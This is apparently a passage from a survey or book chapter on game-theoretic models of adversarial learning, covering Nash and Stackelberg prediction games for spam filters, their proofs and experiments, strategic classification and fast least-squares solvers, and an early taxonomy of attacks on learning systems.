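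A minimax learner would choose w to minimise the largest value of θ_L that the senders could cause. Brückner and colleagues instead assume that the senders minimise θ_G. In their model, neither player sees the other's move before choosing, so each has to predict that move to find its own best one. Brückner and colleagues consider it rational to play a Nash equilibrium only under four conditions: simultaneous moves, full knowledge of both cost functions and sets of moves, self-interest on both sides, and a single equilibrium.

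The last condition matters because the players cannot agree on which equilibrium to play. In an invented example, newsletter senders can mark their mail with either of two kinds of signature, and the provider can set its filter to recognise only one of them. Each side has a loss of 1 if their choices match and 10 if they don't, because the filter then blocks the newsletters. Both matching choices are equilibria, but if the provider plays its strategy from one and the senders play theirs from the other, each side has a loss of 10. In the general game, the loss from such a mismatch can be arbitrarily large.

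### The flawed proof and its repair

The 2009 paper claimed to identify conditions under which the equilibrium is unique. Its proof used the pseudo-Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in either player's move affects the slope of each player's cost. The proof wrote this matrix as the sum of two others, showed that every eigenvalue of each had a positive real part, and concluded that the same was true of the sum.

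Christian Kanzow noticed that this does not follow. A small example shows why:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | 4, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| A + B | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 6 and −2 |

Both A and B have only positive eigenvalues, but their sum has a negative one. The second gap was in showing that the matrix J is positive definite, which the proof needed. This means that zᵀJz is positive for every nonzero vector z. Positive eigenvalues guarantee this for symmetric matrices, but the pseudo-Jacobian is generally not symmetric. For example, A has only positive eigenvalues, but for z = (1, −1), zᵀAz is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2.

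The 2012 paper starts again with existence. According to its Lemma 1, the game has at least one Nash equilibrium if

- both losses are convex in the score and have continuous second derivatives,
- Ω_L and Ω_G are strongly convex (they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere) and also have continuous second derivatives,
- each player's set of possible moves is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex.

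The last requirement does not fit words well, because a convex set that allows both the presence and the absence of a word must also allow half a word. Brückner and colleagues expect that giving the senders these extra moves will usually make the filter more defensive than necessary, but still less defensive than a worst-case filter.

Theorem 8 states that the equilibrium is unique if three further conditions hold:

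- The two losses have the same curvature, ℓ_L″(z, y) = ℓ_G″(z, y), for every score z and label y.
- The penalties are strong enough that ρ_L · ρ_G > τ² · (Σ c_L,i · c_G,i) / (λ_L · λ_G).
- Either both players give each email the same weight, or the cost of changing one email does not depend on how the senders change the others.

In the second condition, λ_L and λ_G are the smallest curvatures of Ω_L and Ω_G in any direction, and τ is the largest possible value of ½|ℓ_L′ + ℓ_G′|. If senders face little penalty for changing their mail, ρ_G is small and the learner has to make ρ_L large, which keeps the weights small. This agrees with the usual advice not to fit the training data closely when future data may look very different.

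The repaired proof splits the pseudo-Jacobian into three parts and shows that one is positive definite and the other two are positive semidefinite. Their sum is therefore positive definite, whereas the eigenvalue property used in the 2009 proof need not carry over to a sum. Positive definiteness rules out a second equilibrium because it implies that the players' slopes differ in a particular direction between any two distinct pairs of moves. At an equilibrium away from the edge of the allowed moves, every slope is zero, so two such equilibria could not differ in this way. The argument also extends to equilibria at the edge.

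Brückner and colleagues call the equal-curvature condition a crucial restriction. The result does not hold for every choice of ℓ_G, which limits how a defender can describe the senders' motives. The weights c_L,i and c_G,i allow more freedom, since they can differ between the players for each email.

### Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine

The paper turns two standard learning methods into games of this kind. In Nash logistic regression, the learner's loss is log(1 + e^(−yz)) and the senders' loss is log(1 + e^z), where y is the email's label and z is its score. The senders' loss doesn't depend on the label because every sender wants his mail delivered.

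A spam message with a score of −2 gives the learner a loss of 2.13 and its sender a loss of 0.13. At +2, these losses are reversed, so the players have opposite interests over spam. But a legitimate email with a score of −2 gives each player a loss of only 0.13. Both losses grow if the score rises, and a zero-sum model cannot represent this shared interest.

The penalty on the learner is ½‖w‖², and the senders pay in proportion to the squared distance between the old and new versions of each email. If both players give all emails the same weight, the equilibrium is unique whenever ρ_L ≥ 1/ρ_G. In that case, setting the slope of the senders' cost to zero gives their best response to a known w:

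ẋᵢ = xᵢ − (1/ρ_G) · P(spam | ẋᵢ) · w

where P(spam | ẋᵢ) is the probability of spam that the classifier assigns to the changed email. The senders shift each email directly against the filter's weights, and they shift it further the more suspicious it still looks. This spammer differs from the one in the 2004 game, who either disguised a message completely or left it alone. Here any reduction in the score is worth something, so he also makes partial disguises.

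The hinge loss of an ordinary support vector machine has a corner, which violates the smoothness condition. The Nash support vector machine uses a new "trigonometric loss", which is zero for emails well on the correct side of the threshold and −yz for those well on the wrong side. Within a distance s of the threshold, a smooth curve joins the two parts:

(s − yz)/2 − (s/π) · cos(πyz/2s)

The paper gives two algorithms for finding the equilibrium. One repeatedly calculates each player's best response to the other's current move, then moves both players only part of the way toward those responses. It chooses the step size so that the players' combined gain from changing their moves, which is zero at the equilibrium, keeps shrinking. In the repeated game of 2004, both players switched fully to a new response in every round and never settled.

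### The 2012 experiments

Brückner and colleagues used four chronologically ordered email collections: 169,612 messages from an email provider, 128,117 from mailing lists with spam added, 108,178 from their own mailboxes, and 75,496 from the public TREC 2007 collection. They measured performance with the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect filter.

They first checked the uniqueness condition by starting the algorithms from different points. All runs reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and even when ρ_L was up to four times smaller than the condition requires. When it was 8 or 16 times too small, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria. The condition is therefore sufficient but somewhat stricter than necessary in practice.

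In the next test, the senders made exactly the changes that the equilibrium predicts. The table shows the F-measure of ordinary and Nash logistic regression, each trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails:

| Collection | Unchanged mail: ordinary / Nash | Equilibrium changes: ordinary / Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 / 0.924 | 0.912 / 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 / 0.984 | 0.958 / 0.976 |
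| Private mail | 0.961 / 0.944 | 0.903 / 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 / 0.979 | 0.955 / 0.961 |

Protecting a filter against attack lowers its performance when nobody attacks. On the provider's mail, the Nash filter loses 0.033 if the senders change nothing and gains 0.013 if they play the equilibrium. If these were the only two possibilities, the Nash filter would do better on average only if the senders played the equilibrium more than about 70% of the time. On the mailing-list data, they would have to play it only about one time in seven.

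These senders match the model as closely as Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer matched theirs. The more informative experiment used real later mail. The researchers trained the filters on old messages, divided each collection's later mail into 20 consecutive periods, and counted the periods in which one filter was significantly better than another. They included a worst-case support vector machine that prepared for the deletion of up to 25 words from each spam message. In the table, wins come before the stroke and losses after it, out of 80 periods:

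| Filter | Against ordinary support vector machine | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against worst-case support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash support vector machine | 65 / 2 | 71 / 2 | 57 / 3 |
| Nash logistic regression | 57 / 8 | 59 / 5 | 57 / 5 |
| Worst-case support vector machine | 20 / 30 | 29 / 19 | |

The Nash filters clearly outperformed the others, especially on the provider's mail. On TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, all the filters performed similarly. The new loss function alone doesn't explain the Nash filters' advantage, because a support vector machine that used it without the game performed worse than the Nash version in 74 periods and better in two.

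The worst-case filter did worse than the ordinary support vector machine more often than it did better, which fits the objection that worst-case models are too pessimistic. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attacker's motive, because the worst-case attacker could only delete words, while the senders in the Nash game could also add them. In the equilibrium of Nash logistic regression for the provider's mail, senders added an average of 22.5 words and deleted 31.2 per spam message. Some of the method's advantage may come simply from accounting for added good words. Giving the worst-case attacker the same moves would have made the comparison better.

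At the same equilibrium, legitimate emails changed very little, with an average of 0.7 words added and 1.0 deleted. This follows from the senders' best response, since a sender gains almost nothing by changing an email that already looks legitimate. The model did not assume that ordinary correspondents write without spam filters in mind.

The Nash filters had the greatest advantage with small and medium-sized training sets. In a test with 50 to 3,200 training emails, the gap narrowed as the number grew, so a large provider with millions of labelled messages might gain less than these results suggest. The line-search algorithm also took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

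### Which model fits which attacker

A worst-case model makes most sense when the defender knows what can change but not why. Globerson and Roweis also had in mind broken sensors and dead camera pixels, which have no motives. The model also suits an attacker who aims to cause harm. Brückner mentions denial-of-service attacks, in which the attacker floods a website with requests to make it unavailable for as long as possible. The attacker's success is then close to the provider's loss, so the fraudster objection has little force.

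When the attacker wants money, separate cost functions describe him better, but the defender has to know what they are. Knowing that spammers want profit may not tell him how they weigh it against the effort of changing their messages. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_G, which sets how heavily the model penalizes senders for changing their mail, by tuning it on more recent messages. It had almost no effect on the filter's performance on those messages, although it mattered more on the later test mail. They concluded that ρ_G is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or other knowledge of the senders, and used a fixed value instead.

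Simultaneous moves suit an attacker who has to prepare his messages without seeing the filter. Brückner and colleagues point out that email providers and credit card companies do not publish full details of their defences, so a model in which the attacker knows everything is usually pessimistic. However, the simultaneous game still requires him to know the provider's cost function, including how much the provider cares about each email. A spammer is unlikely to know this, and he hardly needs to if he can open an account and test his messages. The more he learns from these tests, the more accurate it is to model the learner as moving first and the spammer as responding.

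## Stackelberg prediction games, in which the learner moves first

A spammer who can test messages against a filter doesn't have to predict its weights, so Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 paper replaced the simultaneous moves of the Nash model with a Stackelberg game. The learner commits to a weight vector w, and the senders see it before deciding how to change their mail. Both sides have the same kinds of cost function as in the Nash model.

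Letting the learner move first removes two of the conditions for playing a Nash equilibrium. The senders can now know everything about the filter, and the game can have several equilibria, because the senders see the learner's weights before they act and don't have to guess them. The learner must still know the senders' cost function and assume that they will minimise it.

### One optimisation problem inside another

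For any w, let R(w) be the set of the senders' best responses, meaning the altered samples Ḋ that minimise their cost θ_G(w, Ḋ). The learner solves

minimise over w: max θ_L(w, Ḋ), over all Ḋ in R(w)

The maximum matters only if several responses are equally good for the senders. The learner then assumes they will choose the one that is worst for the learner.

This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem is a constraint on another. To evaluate a single choice of w, the learner must first solve the senders' problem. Robert Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear.

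According to Brückner and Scheffer, the main difficulty is that the senders' actions are limited. For example, a sender cannot delete a word that is no longer in the message. If a small change in w brings the best response to such a limit, the response stops changing smoothly, and the learner can no longer rely on the slope of its cost to find a better w. General-purpose methods usually replace the senders' problem with conditions that its solution must satisfy, then relax those conditions until a solver can handle them. These methods work only for small problems and may not even reach a local optimum.

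### One number per email

Brückner and Scheffer avoid the difficulty by removing the limits. Their senders can move an email to any point in the feature space, at a cost proportional to the squared distance. Moving it at right angles to w would cost them something without changing its score, so their best response moves each email only along w:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw

Here τᵢ is a single number for email i, negative if the sender lowers the score. The new score is w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖². Setting the slope of the senders' cost to zero gives

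τᵢ = −(n/ρ_G) · c_G,i · ℓ_G′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ)

where ℓ_G′ is the rate at which the senders' loss grows with the score. An email therefore moves further if its delivery matters more to the senders, if their loss is steeper at its new score, or if changes are cheaper.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that the learner can find an equilibrium by solving

minimise over w and all τᵢ: Σ c_L,i · ℓ_L(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (ρ_L/2)‖w‖²

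subject to the equation for τᵢ holding for every email. The senders' whole problem has become one equation per email. The largest experiments on the email provider's mail involved 541,713 word features. With 400 training emails, describing the senders' response word by word would take more than 200 million numbers, but the theorem needs only 400.

The theorem requires the senders' loss to be convex and continuously differentiable in the score. It also requires the feature map, the function that turns an email into a list of feature values, to be surjective, so every point in the feature space must describe some possible email. The yes-or-no word features in the experiments do not meet this requirement, so the predicted changes only approximate what senders could do, as in the Nash model.

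The reduced problem is also not convex in general. If the losses are smooth enough, sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of simpler quadratic problems, can efficiently find a locally optimal filter. But a filter far from that one may be better, and the theorem guarantees an equilibrium only for a global optimum of the reduced problem.

The method can also work without an explicit list of features. The best w is a weighted sum of the training emails, so the learner can write every score in terms of a kernel, a function that measures how similar two emails are. It can then compute the filter without working out what the altered emails would look like.

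### A filter with one feature

Suppose a filter measures only one feature, and a spam message has the value 1.5. The senders' loss is simply the score, they care equally about every email, so that c_G,i = 1/n, and ρ_G is 4. The loss has a slope of 1 everywhere, so τ is −(n/4) · (1/n) = −1/4. The sender reduces the feature to 1.5 − w/4, and the score becomes

w · (1.5 − w/4) = 1.5w − w²/4

| Weight w | Score before the response | Feature after the response | Score after the response |
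|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A larger weight makes each unit of the feature count for more, but it also gives the sender more reason to reduce the feature. Up to w = 3, the first effect is stronger and the score rises. Beyond that, the score falls. A weight of 4 gives the same score as a weight of 2, and at w = 6 the sender removes the feature altogether.

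An ordinary support vector machine required to give this message a score of at least 1 can use a weight of 0.67, but the score falls to 0.89 after the sender responds. A Stackelberg learner would choose a weight of 0.76, which gives a score of 1.15 before the response and 1 after it. For a less obvious spam message, with a feature value of 0.5, no weight gives a score of 1 after the response. The highest possible score is 0.25, at w = 1.

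The sender responds to a given w the same way in the Nash and Stackelberg games, but the learner reasons differently. Suppose w is 3 and the sender has reduced the feature to 0.75. A Nash learner treats 0.75 as fixed, so raising w to 4 appears to lift the score from 2.25 to 3. A Stackelberg learner expects the sender to respond by cutting the feature to 0.5, which would lower the score to 2.

Once the altered mail has arrived, the Stackelberg learner has the same incentive to switch to a weight of 4, which would then work better on those messages. As with the human reviewers in the first section's example, it benefits from moving first only if it keeps its commitment.

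### What the senders want

The linear loss in this example is one of three that Brückner and Scheffer consider. If the learner uses the hinge loss, the linear version turns into a known method, the support vector machine with uneven margins, which Yaoyong Li and John Shawe-Taylor proposed in 2003 for classifying documents. Instead of a margin of 1 for every training email, this method requires 1 + κ for spam and 1 − κ for legitimate mail, where in the Stackelberg game

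κ = (n/ρ_G) · c_G,i · ‖w‖²

This is the amount by which the senders will lower the score. Spam therefore needs a larger initial margin, and legitimate mail can have a smaller one. If changes are penalized so heavily that nobody makes them, κ is zero and the method becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

The smaller margin for legitimate mail depends on ordinary correspondents adapting to the filter as readily as spammers do. In the example, κ is 2.25 when w is 3, so a legitimate email needs a margin of only −1.25. Today the filter would block a legitimate email that scores 1.25 above the threshold, but the email counts as perfectly classified because its author is expected to lower the score to −1. If the author writes as usual, the filter blocks the email.

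In the logistic version, the senders' loss is log(1 + e^z), as in Nash logistic regression. Its slope is close to 1 for emails that look like spam and close to zero for those that look legitimate. With w = 3 and the same costs as before, the score of a spam message with a feature value of 1.5 falls from 4.5 to about 2.4. The score of a legitimate email with a value of −1.5 falls only from −4.50 to −4.52, whereas under the linear loss it would fall to −6.75. The logistic version therefore predicts much smaller changes to ordinary legitimate emails, although it still predicts large changes to legitimate emails that look suspicious.

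The third version returns to the worst case, in which the senders' loss is the negative of the learner's. Unless both losses are linear, they cannot both be convex, so Theorem 1 does not apply. The senders' problem still splits into a separate search for the most damaging change to each email. If the learner uses the hinge loss, this is an instance of the method that Teo and colleagues had already proposed for training against the worst of a set of changes.

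### The 2011 experiments

Brückner and Scheffer tested all three versions on the four email collections that they later used for the 2012 Nash paper. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate training messages from the oldest 4,000 emails in each collection, repeating this 20 times, and tested the filters on the later mail in the same way as in 2012. The table again shows significant wins before the stroke and losses after it, out of 80 periods:

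| Filter | Against ordinary support vector machine | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against Teo and colleagues' method | Against Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 69 / 6 | 57 / 5 | 30 / 18 | 16 / 14 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 54 / 6 | 48 / 6 | 23 / 20 | 17 / 33 |
| Stackelberg, worst case | 50 / 8 | 29 / 0 | 10 / 39 | 2 / 57 |
| Nash logistic regression | 72 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 40 / 6 | |

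The logistic version won more often than it lost against every other filter, and the researchers rank it first. But its lead over Nash logistic regression is very small, and the two did not differ significantly in 50 of the 80 periods. The Nash filter also had the better record against the three older methods, and never lost to an ordinary support vector machine or logistic regression. These results support modelling a sender with his own interests, but they don't show that the learner should model itself as moving first.

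Most methods performed about equally well on the TREC 2007 collection, which covers a short period, and the researchers believe that its training and test mail followed nearly identical distributions. The game-based filters had a clear advantage only on the collections that cover several years.

As in the 2012 tests, the game-based filters' advantage shrank as the training set grew, and they took considerably longer to train than ordinary filters. The linear version trained the fastest of the game-based filters, presumably because its equation for τ has an explicit solution.

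The test emails date from 2007 to 2010, when spammers were trying to get past the filters that providers were running. They never saw the weights of the filters in the experiment, which were each trained on 400 old messages. The experiment therefore measures how well each filter copes with several years of changes in email, some of which spammers made to evade other filters. It cannot show how senders would respond to a filter whose weights they had seen. This may explain why the Nash and Stackelberg filters performed so similarly, since the games differ in whether the senders know the weights, and in these data they never did.

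Testing each filter against a simulated sender who minimised his cost would have been more direct, although it would have favoured the filters designed for that sender. Brückner and Scheffer instead checked whether the changes that the logistic version predicts are plausible. At the lowest cost of changing mail, ρ_G = 4, it predicts that senders will add 14.6 words to the average spam message and delete 17.6, but add 1.4 to the average legitimate message and delete 1.6. At ρ_G = 64, it predicts 7.1 additions and 8.7 deletions for spam and practically none for legitimate mail.

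To compare the filters, the researchers chose ρ_G by cross-validation on the 400 training emails. None of these emails was written in response to the new filter, so they could provide little evidence of how much senders would change their emails once it was in use.

### When the attacker moves first

Other researchers let the attacker move first. In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) have the attacker change his instances, after which the defender observes the change and fits the best classifier to the new data. Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla had used the same order in a 2009 workshop paper, *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning*.

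Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues wanted to predict how well a type of classifier would perform in the long run, once both sides had stopped adapting. Their example is a detector that looks for infected computers by counting the emails each one sends. The attacker can slow his malware down to avoid detection, but each email he doesn't send loses him money. The defender can lower the number of emails that triggers detection, but will then flag more healthy computers. At some point neither side gains by adapting further, and the defender can see whether the detector is still good enough to be worth building.

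In the model, the attacker picks a transformation T of the malicious class. If h_T is the defender's best classifier against T, the attacker's expected gain per malicious instance is

W(T) = ∫ g(T, x) · f_T(x) dx, over all x that h_T accepts

where f_T is the distribution of malicious instances after the transformation and g(T, x) is the profit from one that gets through, which falls as the attacker changes it more. He chooses the T with the highest W(T).

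The region the classifier accepts depends on T, so the best T usually can't be found with a formula. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues estimate W(T) by generating transformed instances, retraining the classifier, and averaging the profit over all the instances, counting zero for those the classifier catches. They search for the best T by simulated annealing, which moves at random between neighbouring transformations. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse transformation, which lets it escape local optima. The probability of accepting a worse one falls as the search goes on.

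Their simplest simulation has one feature, with an average of 5 for innocent instances and 1 for malicious ones. The attacker can multiply his values by any number within a given range. An undetected instance earns him 1 minus a penalty for each unit of change, but never less than zero. If he changes nothing, the best classifier misclassifies only 0.22% of instances. With a low penalty, he can disguise his instances well enough to defeat even a retrained classifier. With a penalty of 0.2, his gain at equilibrium is already close to zero. Moving a typical malicious instance from 1 to the innocent average of 5 would then reduce its profit from 1 to 0.2. As the penalty rises to 0.7, his best transformation approaches no change, and the error falls back to nearly zero.

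A feature that separates the classes very well today can therefore be almost useless once attackers adapt. The researchers suggest using the equilibrium error to decide whether a feature, such as a regularly updated list of addresses known to send spam, is worth paying for.

They also applied the model to data from an online lender, where risky applicants could make themselves look safer. They used an approximate method to compute the changes one feature at a time, then retrained a naive Bayes classifier on the altered data. Its accuracy was 89.95% before any changes and about 61% when applicants could change everything for free. When it cost $500 to improve any of five features by one level, such as moving up one band of credit scores, accuracy was 72.28%. Penalties between $300 and $600 gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the lender doesn't need to prepare for the worst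 case, and that doing so might force it to raise interest rates for everyone and lose good borrowers. This conclusion depends on penalties that the researchers chose, and applicants who combined their changes more cleverly than the approximate method did might lower accuracy further.

The order of moves also matters in the provider's game from the first section, where the provider loses only 2 if it leads. If the spammer leads, he pads his messages. The provider would then lose 5 by reviewing them, so it runs the automatic filter alone and loses 4, while the spammer gains 3.

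Brückner and Scheffer argue that letting the attacker move first contradicts the basic idea of an adversarial problem, because the attacker has to reveal how future data will differ before the learner chooses a classifier. The learner then faces only an ordinary training problem on the altered data. The learner-first order is similar to that of the Stackelberg security games Vorobeychik describes in *Adversarial AI*, where a defender first allocates protection and the attacker then responds optimally. These games have been used in homeland security.

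Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. In their account, the defender chooses the features and the type of classifier before the game begins, and the attacker knows that the classifier exists. Within the game, the defender only retunes it after seeing a change in the data. This fairly describes a provider that retrains every night against spammers who change their templates once a month. But for most of the day after each retraining, spammers can test a fixed filter, and the learner-first model describes that period better. Which player should be modeled as moving first depends largely on which side can change its methods faster.

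The 2004 game of Dalvi and colleagues doesn't quite fit either order, because its classifier also responds to the attacker's move but predicts that move from the attacker's costs without seeing it first.

### From spammers to loan applicants

Researchers have since applied models in which the learner moves first to decisions about people who are not criminals. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues, describes a game between a "Jury", which publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant", who sees it and can change his features at a cost before the Jury classifies him. The Contestant wants a favourable decision, while the Jury wants the decision to be correct for his original features.

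Suppose that applicants with a credit score above 600 usually repay their loans, that approval is worth 2 to an applicant, and that raising a score by 50 points costs 1. An applicant will pay to raise his score by up to 100 points if that gets him the loan. If the lender sets the limit at 600, everyone who started above 500 gets approved. If it sets the limit at 700, only applicants who started above 600 get approved, as the lender originally wanted.

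Hardt and colleagues prove that this approach works for a broad class of cost functions, those in which the cost of moving from x to x′ is the larger of zero and c₂(x′) − c₁(x), for some functions c₁ and c₂. The Jury can then find a nearly optimal classifier efficiently by choosing a threshold for c₂, even when the rule that determines the correct decisions is hard to learn. For arbitrary cost functions, getting very close to the best classifier is NP-hard.

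Like the 2004 spammer, the Contestant disguises itself completely or not at all, whereas the senders in the Stackelberg prediction game also make partial changes. The consequences are different when most of the people who respond are honest, as in the lending example, where good borrowers with scores between 600 and 700 have to pay to be recognised as such. The model also treats every change as gaming, although someone who raises his score by paying off debts may have become a safer borrower.

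Performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, is more general still. It allows the data to depend on the deployed model for any reason, even if no one is optimising. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) shows how to express a Stackelberg game as a special case. The leader chooses the model weights, and the follower's best response determines the resulting data distribution. A spammer who reacts to a filter out of habit fits the general framework but not the Stackelberg game, which requires him to choose his best response.

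### Exact solutions for squared errors

The solver that Brückner and Scheffer used could promise only a locally optimal filter. In 2020, Nicholas Bishop and colleagues found a version of the game with an exact solution. The learner predicts a number instead of a class, and both players measure their losses by squared errors. For example, an insurer tries to predict a customer's medical costs y, while the customer alters his answers from x to x̂ to get a prediction closer to a lower figure z. He minimises

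(w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖²

where γ is the cost of altering the answers. His best response changes the prediction to

(w·x + αz) / (1 + α), where α = ‖w‖²/γ

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one he wants. If the honest prediction is $5,000 and he wants $2,000, the insurer predicts $4,000 when α is 0.5 and $3,000 when α is 2. Larger weights again make manipulation more effective, because the same change in the answers moves the prediction further.

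Substituting this formula into the insurer's loss removes the customer's problem and leaves a fraction to minimise. Bishop and colleagues minimised it by bisection, repeatedly guessing the lowest achievable loss and checking whether it was possible. Each check required solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem that is slow to solve when there are many features. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* that each of their test problems needed about 30 checks. They showed that a single semidefinite program is enough, and then reduced it to a simpler second-order cone program. The resulting method was up to 20,000 times faster than bisection.

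The cone program still required a slow decomposition of a large matrix. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed this step by a change of variables:

w̃ = 2w / (√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1)

The squares of the new variables always add up to 1, so the variables lie on a sphere of radius 1. The change of variables removes the fraction and leaves the learner with an ordinary least-squares problem restricted to that sphere. An algorithm can get as close to the optimum as required in time roughly proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the data. With 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and 0.1% of the entries nonzero, the cone program took 18 minutes and the new method took a quarter of a second.

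Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve the same problem on the sphere by alternating between two easy steps. One step solves a system of linear equations whose matrix never changes, so most of the work has to be done only once. The other moves the result back onto the sphere. Their comparison gives the running times in seconds:

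| Examples and features | Nonzero entries | Cone program | Earlier sphere method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 and 30,000 | 0.01% | 342 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 90,000 and 30,000 | 0.01% | 490 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| 20,000 and 10,000 | all | 31 | 16.1 | 16.5 |

The new method was much faster than the cone program on sparse data and about twice as fast on dense data, but it did not consistently beat the earlier sphere method. Wei and colleagues also describe the underlying bilevel problem as NP-hard in general, even with squared losses. Bilevel problems as a class are NP-hard, but the 2021 and 2022 papers had already shown how to solve this one in polynomial time.

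These studies use simulated manipulation to test how quickly and accurately an algorithm can solve the game. In one test, wine producers alter 11 measured properties of their wines to obtain higher quality scores. The exact solution depends on features that can take any value and on squared errors, so it does not directly apply to a spam filter that records which words are present.

Brückner and Scheffer treated all senders as a single player, while *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) presents a method that uses only first derivatives and allows several followers. Researchers are still working on faster ways to find local equilibria in nonlinear bilevel games, as in *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm for Computing Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (2026).

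## How the optimising attacker passed into attack taxonomies, and whether it fits real attackers

The models of 2004–2011 differ over who moves first and what the attacker can see, but they all treat him as an optimiser, and researchers use them to work out how well he can do. Each model gives him a definite goal, puts a penalty or limit on his changes, states what he knows, and assumes he picks the best move available. Real attackers can fit some of these assumptions without fitting the rest. A spammer may know exactly what he wants and what each edit costs him in lost sales, yet still send the first version of his advertisement that reaches his test account.

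### What each model assumed

| Model | Goal | Cost or limit on changes | Knowledge | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | payoff from delivered spam, minus the cost of disguising it | a cost for each changed feature | the ordinary filter and both players' costs, but not that the defender will adapt | the cheapest disguise, if it costs less than the payoff |
| Lowd and Meek, ACRE, 2005 | an accepted instance as close as possible to the one he prefers | a cost for each changed feature, with no upper limit | the features, one instance of each class, and the label of anything he submits | the cheapest evasion, or one within a fixed factor of it |
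| Lowd and Meek, good words, 2005 | half of the blocked spam delivered | the number of added words | general word lists, or the labels of test messages | a useful list of words, not necessarily the best |
| Globerson and Roweis, 2006 | the largest possible loss for the learner | at most K deleted features per instance | the classifier | the most damaging deletion |
| Nelson and colleagues, 2010 | as in ACRE | weighted distance from the preferred instance | one accepted instance and the label of anything he submits | an evasion within a factor of 1 + ε of the cheapest |
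| Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, 2010 | the highest profit after the defender retrains | profit falls as the changes grow | how the defender will retrain | the best transformation that a random search finds |
| Brückner and colleagues, Nash model, 2009–2012 | a low score for his mail, weighed against the changes it takes | a penalty on the squared distance | both players' cost functions, but not the filter's weights | his side of the equilibrium |
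| Brückner and Scheffer, Stackelberg model, 2011 | the same, or in one version the largest loss for the learner | the same | the filter's weights | a best response |

In every row, a single number measures the attacker's success and the list of features stays the same. The good-word attacks assume the least about the attacker's skill. Lowd and Meek tried several methods a spammer might use and measured how well each worked, without claiming that any was optimal.

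The researchers also use the attacker's best move for different purposes. Dalvi and colleagues, like Brückner and colleagues, treat it as a forecast and build a filter for the mail it would produce. Globerson and Roweis treat it as the most harm an attacker could do. In the ACRE problem, an attacker's disguise is judged by comparing its cost with the lowest possible cost. An attacker who plays badly can make the forecast wrong, but he cannot do more harm than the maximum Globerson and Roweis assume.

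### Three axes for sorting attacks

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues, a group at Berkeley, approached the subject from computer security. Their main example was a system that learns to tell normal network traffic from break-ins, and they sorted the attacks on such a system along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the data the classifier learns from. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and looks for mistakes that the classifier already makes.
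- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets malicious instances accepted. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one instance or a few, while an indiscriminate attack will settle for any of a large class. Attacks can also fall between these extremes.

The axes are independent, so they give eight combinations. The evasion studied by Dalvi, Lowd and their colleagues is an exploratory integrity attack. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues illustrated the first two axes with invented attacks on email:

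| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | The spammer sends harmless messages made from the words of a coming advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept it. | The attacker fills spam with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block legitimate mail. |
| Exploratory | The spammer disguises an advertisement. | The attacker puts the victim's address on a spam campaign, and the replies flood the victim's inbox. |

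For the first cell, they rearranged the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words are present treats the two versions identically.

Little in the 2006 paper suggests that the axes came from the formal models. Barreno and colleagues discuss Dalvi's game and the ACRE problem only under related work, after presenting their classification and a mathematical result of their own. They describe what each paper achieved but credit neither for the axes. Integrity and availability are long-established terms in computer security. The researchers also assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, an assumption they call standard security practice.

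The idea of a worst-case opponent for a learning algorithm predates the spam papers. Barreno and colleagues trace it to 1993 work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, in which an opponent can corrupt a share of the training data in any way he likes. If the learner is to misclassify at most a share ε of future instances, the corrupted share must in general stay below ε/(1 + ε). A learner that aims for an error of 10% can therefore tolerate less than 9.1% corrupted data.

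### From categories to games

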